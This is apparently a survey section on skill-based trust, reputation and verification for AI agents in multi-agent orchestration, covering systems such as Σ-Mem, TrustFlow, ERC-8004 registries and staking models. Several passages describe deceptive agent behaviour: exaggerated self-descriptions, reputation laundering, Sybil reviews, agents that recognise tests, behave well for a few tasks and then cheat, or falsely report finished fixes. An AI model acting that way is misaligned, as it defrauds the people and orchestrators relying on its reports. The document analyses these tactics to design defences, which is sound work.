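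This result supports borrowing in principle, but it doesn't guarantee that Xia and Wang's estimator will help. With a fixed $\beta$, the estimator borrows as much from a skill in which the agent performs very differently as from one in which it performs similarly. The James–Stein guarantee also covers only the total error, so individual estimates can get worse, especially for an agent that is exceptional at something, and finding those agents matters most for routing. In Xia and Wang's simulations, borrowing did reduce regret when agents differed widely and their records were short.

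### Comparing tasks instead of naming skills

The methods described so far need someone to decide what the skills are. *Trust Modeling with Context Representation and Generalized Identities* (Rehák and Pěchouček, 2007) describes agents and situations by their features and attaches trust to points in the resulting space, instead of to fixed identities. The model is meant to work even when agents have no proven identity, rarely meet twice and meet in different circumstances.

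Language models have made it easy to place tasks in such a space. They can turn a text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a direction, and texts with similar content have embeddings that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Feng, Yang and Poria (2026), in *Σ-Mem*, use embeddings to remember which agents have been reliable on which questions. For each agent, the memory holds a square table of numbers, $M$, which starts at zero. After a question with embedding $\phi_t$ (a column of numbers of length 1), the memory updates the table:

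$$M \leftarrow \gamma M + \eta\, c_t\, \phi_t\phi_t^{\top}.$$

Here $c_t$ is +1 if the agent was right and −1 if it was wrong, and $\eta$ sets the size of each update. The factor $\gamma$, which lies between 0 and 1, makes old results fade, like the forgetting factor in the beta reputation system. When a new question with embedding $\phi$ arrives, the agent's score is $\phi^{\top} M \phi$. Multiplying this out shows what the table does:

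$$\text{score} = \eta \sum_t \gamma^{\,\text{age}_t}\, c_t\, (\phi_t\cdot\phi)^2.$$

Each past result counts in proportion to the square of its similarity to the new question. A similarity of 0.9 gives a weight of 0.81, 0.5 gives 0.25, and 0.1 gives only 0.01. This is borrowing with a separate coupling for every pair of tasks. In the running example, if we ignore fading and treat coding as unrelated, B overtakes C in bill-splitting once the similarity between bill-splitting and payments passes 0.5. The weight at that point is 0.25, the same threshold as for $\beta$.

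This score is a sum, not a rate like Xia and Wang's estimate. Without fading, 60 correct answers out of 100 on similar questions give a score of 20 (with $\eta$ at 1), while 15 out of 15 give only 15. In Feng and colleagues' set-up, every agent answers the same questions, so no agent gains from a longer record. In an open market, the score would favour busy agents over accurate ones.

Σ-Mem keeps a second table that records which agents tend to be right or wrong together, since agreement between agents that share mistakes is weak evidence. For each question, it compares every agent's result with the group's average. If all the agents fail, none differs from the average, so the update records nothing about their shared failure. Feng and colleagues found that sending each question to the agent with the highest score beat both majority voting and always using the best single agent.

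Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *EMS*, use similarity for a narrower purpose, which is to make majority voting cheaper. Their system consults nine language models in order of estimated reliability and stops once the remaining votes cannot change the result. To estimate how reliable a model is on a new question, the system finds up to $k$ of the most similar questions that the model has answered before and calculates

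$$S = \frac{\rho + m\bar{z}}{2\rho + m}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of questions found, and $\bar{z}$ is the model's success rate on them, with more weight on the most similar ones. The prior adds $\rho$ imaginary successes and $\rho$ imaginary failures. If $\rho$ is 1 and the questions are all equally similar, the score is the beta formula applied to part of the record. A model that succeeded on four of five questions would then score 5/7, or 0.71.

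The prior keeps a lucky start from counting for too much, but similarity has a limited effect. A past question with a similarity of 0.9 gets only about 1.5 times the weight of one with a similarity of 0.5, compared with more than three times in Σ-Mem. And $m$ counts each retrieved question as one, however similar it is, so while a model's history is still short, ten barely related questions outweigh the prior as much as ten nearly identical ones.

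EMS has no access to correct answers, so it counts a model as successful when it agreed with the final vote. A model that is right when most of the others are wrong is therefore rated less reliable. This makes sense for predicting which models will join the majority, but an orchestrator that uses these ratings to find the most competent agent could instead choose the one that agrees with the majority most often.

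Ordering the models by task also had mixed results. A majority vote of all nine models was right 87.01% of the time on average across five benchmarks, and EMS matched this accuracy with an average of 5.84 models per question. Using the same order for every question gave the same accuracy with slightly fewer models, 5.71. But EMS used 17% fewer tokens (the pieces of text that models process) than the fixed order, perhaps because it called on less wordy models earlier.

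Σ-Mem and EMS both assume that tasks with similar embeddings need similar skills. A request to debug a program and a request to audit its security may share most of their wording, so either system could rely heavily on an agent's results in one skill to estimate the other, even though these are the two skills that Chishti and colleagues most want to keep apart. Correlations between agents' actual results on the two tasks could reveal the difference, but only after enough agents had done both.

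### Passing on reputation by topic

Seliuchenko (2026), in *TrustFlow*, combines embeddings with the method behind EigenTrust, in which trust flows from agent to agent until the values settle. Each agent $j$ has a reputation vector $R_j$, another arrow in the embedding space. Its direction shows what the agent is known for, and its length shows how strong that reputation is. When agent $i$ calls on agent $j$, some of $i$'s reputation passes to $j$:

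$$R_j^{\text{new}} = \alpha\sum_i w_{ij}\, f(R_i, e_{ij}) + (1-\alpha)\,T_j + C_j.$$

The embedding $e_{ij}$ represents the topic of the call, and $w_{ij}$ is the share of $i$'s calls that go to $j$, with more weight on paid calls. $T_j$ is a starting reputation based on the content $j$ has published, and $C_j$ adds reputation from outside the network. With $\alpha$ at 0.85, each round shrinks any remaining difference by at least 15%, so the values are guaranteed to settle.

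The function $f$ sets how much reputation a call passes on. In the version that did best on the full test network, it is $\max(0, R_i\cdot e_{ij})\,e_{ij}$, so a caller passes on only as much reputation as it has in the topic of the call. If a well-known medical agent asks another agent a medical question, it passes on a lot of medical reputation. If it asks about tax, it passes on little, because its own reputation in tax is small. To find an agent for a task, the system multiplies each agent's reputation vector by the embedding of the request and ranks the agents by the results.

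Some reputation still carries over between topics because the embeddings of different fields overlap. In Seliuchenko's data, the similarity between fields fell from 0.87–0.93 to 0.25–0.60 after a correction removed what all the embeddings had in common. Even then, an agent with a very large reputation in a neighbouring field can outrank a specialist with a modest one.

Seliuchenko tested the system on 50 agents in eight fields, including medicine, law and coding. The network had 70 interactions with known content and 612 with hidden content. The system guessed the topic of each hidden interaction from the two agents' profiles. For each of ten requests, Seliuchenko counted how many of the top five agents worked in the right field. On average, 78% did. More data made a bigger difference than most changes to the formula. When the system used only interactions with known content, this share rose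 from 68% to 78% as their number grew from 70 to 156.

This test measures whether TrustFlow finds agents in the right field, not whether they do good work. TrustFlow counts calls as endorsements even if the work was bad, unless someone flags the agent afterwards. The starting reputations also come from the agents' own descriptions, which already indicate their fields. A high score is therefore weak evidence that TrustFlow can recognise competence.

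Seliuchenko also simulated several attacks:

| Attack | Share of top five in the right field |
|---|---|
| None | 78% |
| Two finance agents call each other and popular agents in other fields | 78% |
| Two medical agents call each other and other medical agents | 74% |
| A malicious agent boosts a clean intermediary, which calls a popular agent | 78% |
| Five finance agents call one another in a ring | 80% |

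These figures are coarse, since ten requests with five places each make only 50 places, and the largest drop, of four points, amounts to two of them. The figures can also fail to show a successful attack, because a dishonest finance agent that reaches the top five for a finance request counts as a correct result. This may be why the ring appeared to improve the system. More reassuringly, two malicious agents that made 148 calls, more than twice the number of interactions with known content, still ranked only 39th and 42nd out of 50.

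Seliuchenko uses the term "reputation laundering" for the attack with the intermediary. The attack failed because reputation flows from the caller to the agent it calls, so the malicious agent gained nothing from boosting another agent. In cross-skill laundering, an agent earns a record in an easy skill so that it will be trusted in another. This needs no intermediary, and none of these attacks tests for it.

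## The case for checking or securing each task

The methods described so far all predict an agent's next result from past ones. Defining skills more finely does not make that prediction safe in an open market, where anyone can register an agent. An owner can replace the model behind an agent overnight while the agent keeps its record. A dishonest owner can buy good reviews, or build a good record and abandon it after one large theft. Some designers therefore want the orchestrator to give past results little weight and instead rely on recent tests and checks of the finished work, or require the agent to post a deposit that it loses if it cheats.

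### Claims that cost nothing

When an agent has no record, an orchestrator may have little to judge it by except the agent's own description of itself. In *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, Prakash (2026) simulated ten agents whose true quality ranged from 0.45 to 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. Seven reported their quality almost exactly. The other three overstated theirs by 0.35 to 0.45, so their claims were the highest. Choosing an agent at random for each of 100 tasks gave an average quality of 0.68. Choosing the agent with the highest claim gave 0.55, because the router picked an exaggerator every time. Choosing by attested quality, which a trusted third party has confirmed, gave 0.95.

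That 0.95 is what perfect attestation would achieve, since the simulated router used each agent's true quality. The harm from self-description also depends on the set-up. Prakash varied the share of dishonest agents, the size of their exaggerations and the size of the pool. Following agents' claims was worse than choosing at random in 10 of the 36 combinations, mostly those in which at least 30% of the agents exaggerated considerably.

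Prakash also ran ten reasoning tasks on three real agents. The weakest, a Claude Haiku model limited to answers of one or two sentences, claimed to be the best. Choosing agents by their claims gave an average score of 8.90 out of 10. Attested routing did no better than random choice, and both averaged 9.30. All of this is evidence against relying on an agent's description of itself, which is different from a record of its performance. Prakash's own protocol would label each claim about a skill with its source, and one permitted source is performance the system has observed.

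Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, explains why a market in which agents advertise their skills may not correct itself. The title refers to the economist George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of markets in which buyers cannot judge quality, such as the market for used cars. Buyers will pay only an average price, so owners of good cars withdraw, the average quality falls, and more owners withdraw. Similarly, an owner who spends money making an agent reliable earns no more than the owners of unreliable agents if those agents can advertise the same skill.

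Mittal proposes making false claims expensive. An agent would publish evidence with each claim, such as a 91% success rate on a named benchmark, with the model version and an expiry date. Orchestrators could send it tasks with known answers. Independent attesters could publish test transcripts that anyone can reproduce, and lose a deposit if repeating the test shows they inflated the result. If an incompetent agent gains $g$ by passing as competent and must spend $c$ to keep up the pretence, overclaiming is unprofitable when $c > g$. Competent agents must also be able to pass the tests without spending much, or they will not take them.

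This result comes from a formal model, and Mittal's simulation uses invented agents, so we can't tell from them how large $c$ would be in practice. Mittal also acknowledges that an agent and an attester can collude, and that outsiders can't reproduce tests for every skill. The evidence is supposed to expire when the model changes, but an owner who secretly changes the model may keep benefiting from the old evidence until its expiry date.

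### Records that anyone can write

ERC-8004, the blockchain standard introduced earlier, lets anyone add to an agent's record. It defines three registries, which cover agents' identities, feedback, and independent checks of their work. Each feedback record has a number and up to two free-text tags. Software that reads the registry can average the numbers from records that share a tag, so if clients tagged their ratings "coding" or "payments", it could calculate a separate score for each skill.

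The standard doesn't attach a scale to a tag. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* gives the example of 19 Ethereum records tagged "review". Their median value was 4, but about a quarter were 86 or higher, so some clients were apparently rating out of 5 and others out of 100. An agent with a perfect 5 out of 5 would then rank below one with 30 out of 100. Filtering by tag can't fix this because the tags are identical. The study recommends a shared list that gives each tag a unit and a permitted range.

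Even on a common scale, most of the feedback would be hard to trust. Depending on the blockchain, 98.7% to 100% of the records had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. The researchers also traced the first source of money in each reviewer's wallet, and flagged reviewers who shared a source as likely Sybils, meaning accounts controlled by one person. These made up 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. Shared funding doesn't prove shared control, since a platform may fund many unrelated users, but the largest groups also gave one agent after another the same scores and tags. Without the flagged feedback, 86.8% of rated agents on Base would have no rating.

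Changing a score costs very little. The registry accepts almost any number as a rating, and its built-in summary is a plain average. The agent with the most feedback had 1,552 records averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would prevent this, but an agent with four ratings averaging 80 would need only four ratings of 100 to reach 90. The median agent needed just one. Posting one rating costs about $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base. The median agent on Base had received $0.70 in payments, about 259 times the cost of moving its score.

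*A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) covers the first 10,000 such agents, all registered within eight hours. Liu could retrieve and read descriptions for only 72 of them, and 65.8% of the feedback came from a single address. The standard's registry for independent checks, which is the part closest to what critics of reputation want, was almost empty.

ERC-8004 was only a few months old when both studies collected their data, and few of the registered agents offered a service. Still, the findings are a strong reason not to rely on records that anyone can write. They are much weaker evidence against the kind of record Xia and Wang assume, which an orchestrator builds from outcomes it has verified itself.

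### Testing agents before use

An orchestrator can do without reviews if it gives each agent questions whose answers it already knows. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, adapt a method that Roger Cooke developed for weighing the forecasts of human experts. Each language model answers a set of test questions, called seed questions, by giving a probability to every possible answer. If $p_j$ is the probability it gave to the correct answer to question $j$, its score over $N$ questions and its weight are

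$$s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log p_j, \qquad w \propto e^{s}.$$

The orchestrator then averages the models' probabilities for a new question using these weights.

With natural logarithms, $e^s$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities a model assigned to the correct answers, so a confident mistake lowers it sharply. Suppose two models each get three of four questions right. The first assigns the correct answers probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01, and the second assigns them 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3. The geometric means are 0.29 and 0.50, so the second model gets 63% of the combined weight. Counting right answers would have given the two models equal weight.

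Zheng and Zhang compared giving each model a separate weight for each subject with giving it one weight overall. In one test, they combined three real models with five artificial experts that were generally reliable but confidently wrong about economics. On economics questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, a majority vote was right 71.6% of the time, one weight per model 84.7%, and subject weights 88.9%.

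The difference was smaller with seven real models of varying quality. One weight per model did better with five seed questions per subject (86.52% against 85.85%), but subject weights did better with fifty (87.42% against 86.78%). A test result is a short record, so like any other record kept by skill, it rests on little evidence.

The artificial experts were as bad at economics in the test as they were afterwards, but a dishonest agent that recognises a test can answer it properly and cheat later. Questions from a public benchmark are easy to recognise. Zheng and Zhang also warn that the weights may not carry over if the seed questions differ from the real ones. An agent could do well on multiple-choice questions about payments and still enter the wrong amount when it operates a payment app.

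### Money at stake

A stake is money that an agent deposits and loses if it cheats. It gives the agent a reason to behave well after the test is over. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) examines when an agent needs this extra incentive. In its model, an agent earns a fee on the business it handles, but it can also steal part of that business and start again under a new identity. A better reputation brings more business, which raises both what the agent would lose by cheating and what it could steal.

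If reputations change slowly and there is no stake, a better reputation makes cheating more tempting when

$$\theta > \frac{f}{1-\beta}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the share of the agent's current business that it can steal, $f$ is the fee as a share of that business, and $\beta$ is today's value of a dollar due next period. The right-hand side is the present value of collecting the fee in every period from now on.

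In Gatta and colleagues' main example, the agent can steal 70% of its business and earns a 6% fee. If $\beta$ is 0.9, the fees on each dollar of regular business are worth $0.06/0.1$, or 0.60 dollars, less than the 0.70 the agent could steal. A small agent still stays honest, because returning under a new identity costs 5% of the most business any agent can attract. By their formula, cheating pays once an agent's business passes about 45% of that maximum, so the agents with the best reputations are the most dangerous. If $\beta$ is 0.95, the fees are worth 1.20 dollars, and a better reputation gives an agent more reason to stay honest.

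Now suppose that $\beta$ is 0.9 and the agent must stake 20% of the business it handles. An agent that steals nets only 0.50 dollars per dollar of business after losing its stake. If locking up the stake costs 3% of its value per period, honest work is worth 0.54 dollars, so cheating no longer pays at any level of reputation. But a larger stake also makes extra business less profitable, and in the model an honest agent then puts less effort into quality. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating.

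The model assumes that an agent that steals always loses its stake. In practice, someone has to run a check to establish that the agent cheated. Stakes also give little protection against an honest agent that lacks the skill, unless it knows its own limits and declines the work.

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) limits the damage in another way, by capping how much money honest buyers can have at risk. The system links agents and records how much trust, in money, each extends to others. A buyer can pay an unfamiliar agent only through chains of links with enough unused capacity, and the payment reserves that capacity. If the buyer reports that the work was good, the system releases the capacity and adds the amount paid to the buyer's direct link to the seller. If the buyer reports bad work, the system permanently removes the reserved capacity.

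Suppose honest agents have extended $20 of trust in total to a fraudster's agents. The fraudster can create thousands of identities that vouch for one another, but every payment from an honest buyer still has to cross the original links, so no more than $20 is at risk at any one time. In tests with up to 10,000 of these fake identities, known as Sybils, the amount at risk stayed at the limit, but it grew in proportion to the number of identities under a policy that only counted positive reviews. Authorising a payment over a direct link, which would be the common case, costs about $0.04 to $0.21.

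The cap limits losses at any one moment, but not over time. If a buyer doesn't notice bad work before the feedback deadline, the system releases the capacity and the fraudster can use it again. The cap also blocks honest trade. In a network that Zhang and colleagues built from Ethereum transactions, 44% of sampled payments were impossible because the links could not carry enough. AgentValve still relies partly on reputation, since sellers earn capacity by satisfying buyers. It also doesn't separate skills, so it leaves room for cross-skill laundering.

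### When a check is worth its cost

Checking every result would make most of these devices unnecessary, but checks cost money and time. For a single task, the orchestrator should check when

$$\text{cost of the check} < \text{chance of failure} \times \text{loss the check would prevent}.$$

Suppose a failed payment costs $8 to fix, and a $2 check would catch any mistake in time. Checking saves money if the agent fails more than 25% of the time. In the running example, B fails at 10% of payments, for an expected loss of $0.80 per payment, so the orchestrator should accept B's work unchecked. A fails at 60%, for an expected loss of $4.80, so checking is well worth it. If the check caught only half of A's mistakes, it would prevent an expected loss of $2.40 and would barely be worth the $2.

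The threshold makes the best policy change abruptly. An agent that fails 24% of the time should go unchecked, while one that fails 26% of the time should have every payment checked. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) finds such jumps in a more general model, in which a worker can do a task alone, delegate it to an AI and check the result, or delegate it without checking. A small change in the worker's or the AI's ability can change which option is best.

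Language models often get this calculation wrong. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) gave seven models scenarios where they could pay to test a collaborator before relying on it. Testing was the best choice in 42 scenarios and a waste in 32. In one of those 32, a test cost 0.30 but reduced the expected loss by only 0.046, and six of the seven models still bought it. The benefit of a test in these scenarios includes its value for later decisions. The single-task rule omits that value, so it undervalues checking an agent that the orchestrator expects to use again.

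Checking a random share of tasks takes less work than checking every task, and an agent that doesn't know which tasks will be checked has to be careful with all of them. But pay becomes erratic if it depends on the checks. If the orchestrator checks one task in twenty, it has to multiply each reward or penalty by twenty to keep average pay the same. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested rates from 5% to 100% and found that payments varied much more as checks became rarer, with no agent checked in some rounds.

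Some apparent checks add little information. Kurni (2026) points out in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* that agents on different models can still make the same error if they work from the same faulty source, and an orchestrator that checks only close votes would miss it. An agent's own report that it has finished a job also adds little. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) compares agents' claims to have fixed a fault with the changes in the code. It also cites research showing that language models used as judges are unreliable and open to manipulation, so a second model's approval may not establish that the job was done.

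### Why records still matter

Payments and code suit this approach because a program can often check whether they worked. Many other outputs can't be checked this way. Checking a translation properly requires reading both texts, which can take nearly as much work as redoing the translation. A forecast may take years to prove right or wrong. Checking afterward also doesn't help much if the agent has already deleted the only copy of a file. For such tasks, the orchestrator has to decide which agent to trust before it sees the result, and a stake or spending limit doesn't show which agent is best at the work.

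The rule for checking also needs a chance of failure, and for most agents the best source for that is their record. A's overall success rate of 80% gives an expected loss of about $1.60 on a payment, which would make a $2 check look wasteful. A's record in payments gives an expected loss of $4.80, so the check is worth making, but an orchestrator with only the overall success rate would skip it.

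Checking tasks is how an orchestrator builds a record of verified outcomes for each skill. If it saves the result of each payment check, it can check less often as evidence accumulates, instead of gathering the same information again. With the beta formula, a new agent starts with an estimated failure rate of 50%, so in the example above its first payments are worth checking. After three successes in a row, the estimate falls to 20%, and checking is no longer worthwhile. An agent that knows this could behave well for three payments and cheat on the fourth, so the orchestrator should still check some later payments at random.

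## Whether trust by skill improves results

An orchestrator that keeps verified results for each skill can rank agents by skill, and it can also use an agent's results on related skills to estimate its ability at a given one. Researchers often report the benefits of these two methods together, although the methods help under nearly opposite conditions.

Ranking agents by skill helps when different agents are best at different skills, which is more likely when the correlation between skills is low. Borrowing evidence from other skills helps when there are few records for a skill and the skills are correlated. If every agent is exactly as good at bill-splitting as at payments, separate rankings gain nothing because the same agent is best at both. Combining the records, however, gives the orchestrator more evidence about each skill. If how well an agent codes is unrelated to how well it handles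 payments, separate rankings are most useful and borrowing only adds error. Both methods can help in the same pool of agents only if some skills are correlated and others aren't.

Xia and Wang conclude that skill-conditional trust works better when skills are correlated, yet in their data from real agents the gain is larger where the correlation is lower. These results don't contradict each other, because the conclusion comes from a simulation of borrowing, while the data from real agents come from comparing separate rankings with a single one, without borrowing.

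### Borrowing in a simulation

Xia and Wang simulated 12 agents with four skills. The skills formed two pairs, and the skills in each pair were related. They set every agent's true competence, generated a record from it, let each method pick an agent for each skill, and measured the routing regret. They ran 500 trials for each combination of settings.

Borrowing helped most when agents differed widely and had short records. With heterogeneity $H$ at 0.6 and one task per agent in each skill, regret was 0.176 with separate records and 0.107 with borrowing, about 40% lower. The two methods converged as records grew, because an agent's own results in a skill outweighed anything borrowed. When agents differed little, a global score was enough.

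Those settings are extreme. $H$ measures the typical gap between two agents' success rates in a skill, so 0.6 means a gap of 60 percentage points. The real agents had an $H$ of 0.22, and agents whose competence in each skill was picked at random between 0 and 1 would reach only about 0.4. If $H$ means the same in the simulation as in the analysis of real agents, nearly all the simulated agents were either very good or nearly useless at any given skill.

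Xia and Wang also base their recommended coupling strength on the simulation. In a setting with short records and perfectly correlated skills, regret fell from 0.160 without borrowing to 0.109 at a $\beta$ of 0.1, and higher values added little. This may be because borrowing only breaks ties when records are so short. With one pass-or-fail task in each of two related skills, any $\beta$ between 0 and 1 ranks the possible records in the same order: agents that passed both tasks, then those that passed only in the skill needed, then only in the other, then neither. A $\beta$ of 0.01 would therefore work as well as 0.1. Longer records can need a different $\beta$, so this result is a weak reason to use 0.1 in general.

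When the skills in each pair were uncorrelated, borrowing between them with a fixed $\beta$ raised regret by 0.018 compared with keeping separate records. Adaptive coupling, which borrows only in proportion to the measured correlation, never did worse than separate records in these simulations.

### Separate rankings on AppWorld

To find out whether real agents differ enough to make separate rankings worthwhile, Xia and Wang propose the Conditional Information Value Test, or CIVT. It needs only a log of past results, so no agent has to run again. It compares three ways of choosing an agent for the tasks in the log:

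- the agent with the best overall average, for every task
- the best agent in each skill, for all tasks in that skill
- the best agent on each individual task, which no router could know in advance

The value of conditioning on skill is the difference between the first two averages,

$$\Delta_{\text{sk}} = V(\text{best per skill}) - V(\text{best overall}).$$

The test labels a pool green if this gain is at least 0.03, choosing the best agent for each task would gain at least 0.05, and no single agent is best at every skill. Xia and Wang chose the thresholds as the smallest gains worth having in practice, not as tests of statistical significance.

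The log came from AppWorld's public leaderboard. Its 14 agents combine four language models, including GPT-4o and LLaMA 3 70B, with four scaffolds, the programs that prompt a model and carry out its actions. All 14 attempted the same 168 tasks, and Xia and Wang sorted these into seven skills by the main app each task used. The best single agent succeeded on 48.8% of tasks. Choosing the best agent for each skill raised the success rate to 54.2%, and choosing the best agent for each task raised it to 79.8%. The gain from choosing by skill was 0.054, or 0.041 on AppWorld's graded score, which gives partial credit.

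Xia and Wang then repeated the test on the three difficulty levels within those 168 tasks and on a separate set of 380 harder tasks that the same agents had attempted. $C$ is the average correlation between skills, and the gain is the increase in the graded score.

| Pool | Tasks per agent and skill | Gain | Label | C | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal tasks, difficulty 3 | 9.0 | 0.059 | Green | 0.68 | 0.22 |
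| Normal tasks, difficulty 1 | 11.4 | 0.063 | Green | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Normal tasks, difficulty 2 | 12.0 | 0.089 | Green | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| All 168 normal tasks | 24.0 | 0.041 | Green | 0.79 | 0.22 |
| 380 challenge tasks | 47.5 | 0.010 | Amber | 0.82 | 0.24 |

Xia and Wang attribute the modest gains to the pool, whose agents run on a few similar models. They expect larger gains in open markets with more specialised agents. They also see the amber label as evidence that the test can distinguish between pools.

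They place these pools on the map they drew from the simulation, but $C$ is the correlation within each pair of related skills in the simulation and the average correlation over all pairs of skills on AppWorld. If the two simulated pairs are unrelated to each other, a simulated pool with a $C$ of 1 has an average correlation of only 0.33 over all pairs. AppWorld's 0.79 means that its agents tend to be either good at nearly everything or bad at nearly everything, which favours a global score much more than the simulation does.

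### How much of the gain could be luck

The main weakness of the AppWorld result is that Xia and Wang used the same log to choose the best agent for each skill and to measure its success. As long as both averages weight the skills in the same way, the measured gain can't be negative, because the agent chosen for each skill did at least as well on it as the best agent overall. Some agents will also have been chosen because they were lucky. Xia and Wang report no test on tasks that weren't used to choose the agents.

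A rough calculation shows how large the effect of luck could be. Suppose $M$ equally good agents each succeed with probability $p$ on $n$ independent tasks in each of $K$ skills. Choosing by skill can't help, but the log will show an apparent gain of about

$$e_M\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}\left(1-\frac{1}{\sqrt{K}}\right).$$

The square root is the typical random error in one agent's success rate in one skill. The factor $e_M$ is how many such errors above the average the luckiest of $M$ agents lies, about 1.70 for 14 agents and 0.85 for three. The last factor accounts for the luck of the best agent overall, which is smaller because its success rate is measured over $K$ times as many tasks.

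Fourteen identical agents with a true success rate of 50% would show an apparent gain of about 0.11 when tested on 24 tasks in each of seven skills. The winners of the seven skills would seem to succeed about 67% of the time, and the best agent overall about 57%. CIVT would almost always label this pool green. The pool would also pass the other two conditions, because different agents would win different skills by chance and almost every task would have at least one agent that succeeded.

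In the real pool, many agents are probably too weak to win a skill by luck, so it may be more realistic to assume fewer close competitors. Three identical agents would show a gain of about 0.05, almost the same as the 0.054 that Xia and Wang found. But both figures are too high for AppWorld because its agents all attempted the same tasks. A very hard task counts against every agent, so it doesn't help any of them win.

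The five pools fit this explanation fairly well. The gain is smallest in the pool with the most tasks per agent and skill, and all three pools with about ten tasks show larger gains than the pool with 24. But luck should matter most with nine tasks, and the gain there is only the third largest. Xia and Wang explain the same pattern by correlation, which is lowest in the small pools. But random errors also reduce measured correlations, so short records would lower $C$ and raise the apparent gain even if the agents stayed the same. Short records also inflate $H$. Fourteen identical agents with 24 independent tasks per skill would have a measured $H$ of about 0.14.

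Some of the gain may be real, since scaffolds and models do differ. The true gain could be anywhere from nothing to roughly the reported figure. To help settle the matter, Xia and Wang could split the log, choosing each skill's agent on half of the tasks and measuring its success on the other half. If the agents were identical, the gain would then average zero. This test would take no more work than CIVT does, and it could give a negative result.

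*Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) offers a stricter method. It derives a range that has a stated probability of containing the true accuracy of choosing the best model for each type of task, even when the same data are used to pick those models. The range allows for error in every combination of model and task type. AppWorld has 98 such combinations and only 168 tasks, so by a rough calculation the 95% range for the success rate would run from about 0.2 to 1. Confirming a gain of 0.05 this way would take far more tasks.

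### Predicting before the outcome is known

Feng and colleagues avoided this problem in their tests of Σ-Mem, the memory that scores agents by their results on similar questions. Σ-Mem selected an agent before the results were available and recorded them afterward. The agents were three small models: Gemma 3 4B for mathematics, Phi-4-mini for answering questions from documents, and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B for programming. The researchers warmed up the system on 2,963 tasks of those three kinds, then tested it on 17,403 questions from six other benchmarks.

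| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Model chosen at random | 54.9% |
| Best single model | 57.5% |
| Majority vote | 59.1% |
| Routing by task-specific record | 60.7% |
| Best model for each benchmark | 60.8% |

Routing by record beat the best single model by about three points and nearly matched the best model for each benchmark, even though both of those were chosen in hindsight and routing was not. This is better evidence for basing trust on skill than the AppWorld comparison.

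Most of the advantage comes from one benchmark. On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning problems, Gemma got 28.7% right, Qwen 12.8% and Phi 10.7%. Based on the accuracies Feng and colleagues report, sending BBH to Gemma and everything else to Qwen would score 60.1%. BBH is also the only one of the six benchmarks where routing beat the majority vote, because the two weaker models could outvote Gemma. Across the other five, the majority vote was right about 81% of the time and routing about 80%.

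The memory did capture some finer differences, such as those between kinds of question in SuperGLUE, a benchmark of language understanding. Phi scored highest of the three models on one kind, with 85.4%, but only 30.3% on another, where Qwen scored 88.8%. Routing scored about 82.3% on SuperGLUE overall, above the best single model's 80.7%.

The set-up favoured keeping records by task in two ways. First, Feng and colleagues picked models with complementary strengths. In the warm-up tasks, Gemma solved 81% of the mathematics problems but only 13% of the questions about documents, while Phi answered 84% of the document questions. Few real pools of agents differ so sharply. Second, the memory recorded whether each of the three models was right on every question, which gave it about 52,000 graded answers. An orchestrator that sends each task to one agent would get only a third as many. When Feng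 and colleagues withheld the grades for some questions, accuracy fell.

Another experiment compared the memory with a global beta score on 2,685 questions in mathematics, document reading and programming. Feng and colleagues also made the records misleading. They found questions that the usually strongest model had answered correctly and another model had not, then swapped the two models' answers in a given share of them. The table gives the accuracy of each method. The task-specific record has a range because the experiment used five different models to represent the questions.

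| Share of answers swapped | Global score | Task-specific record | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4% | 64.6–77.4% | 55.7% |
| 50% | 58.2% | 56.2–57.9% | 62.9% |
| 70% | 67.3% | 65.4–67.5% | 69.7% |
| 90% | 75.2% | 74.8–76.9% | 75.8% |

Without swaps, the models had different strengths, and the task-specific record did much better than the global score. The global score was a weak baseline because its forgetting factor of 0.9 limited it to about the last ten questions, but the task-specific record also beat always using the best single model by 9 to 22 points. With 90% of the answers swapped, Qwen was the best choice for most questions, so the kind of record the orchestrator kept made little difference.

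With 50% of the answers swapped, half of the history contradicted the other half, and routing by record did worse than using Qwen for everything. Feng and colleagues also tested a version in which a central model reads the three answers and the memory influences which one it trusts. With half the answers swapped, the memory lowered accuracy for four of the five central models, from 68.9% to 66.0% for the largest. Only the smallest and weakest improved. Feng and colleagues argue that the memory faithfully reflected ambiguous evidence. That is true, but an orchestrator would still have done better to ignore the memory.

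### How far one general ability explains performance

There is less reason to rank models separately for each skill if a model that is good at one is usually good at the others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank language models. It measured the rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks, which is 1 when both put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

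Studies have found that a single factor explains most of the variation in models' benchmark scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) examined 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) puts the figure at 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks, compared with 40–60% in human intelligence tests. But it also found a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, a test of hard general knowledge. MMLU-Pro was not one of the five benchmarks, so the 90% figure depends partly on which tests were included.

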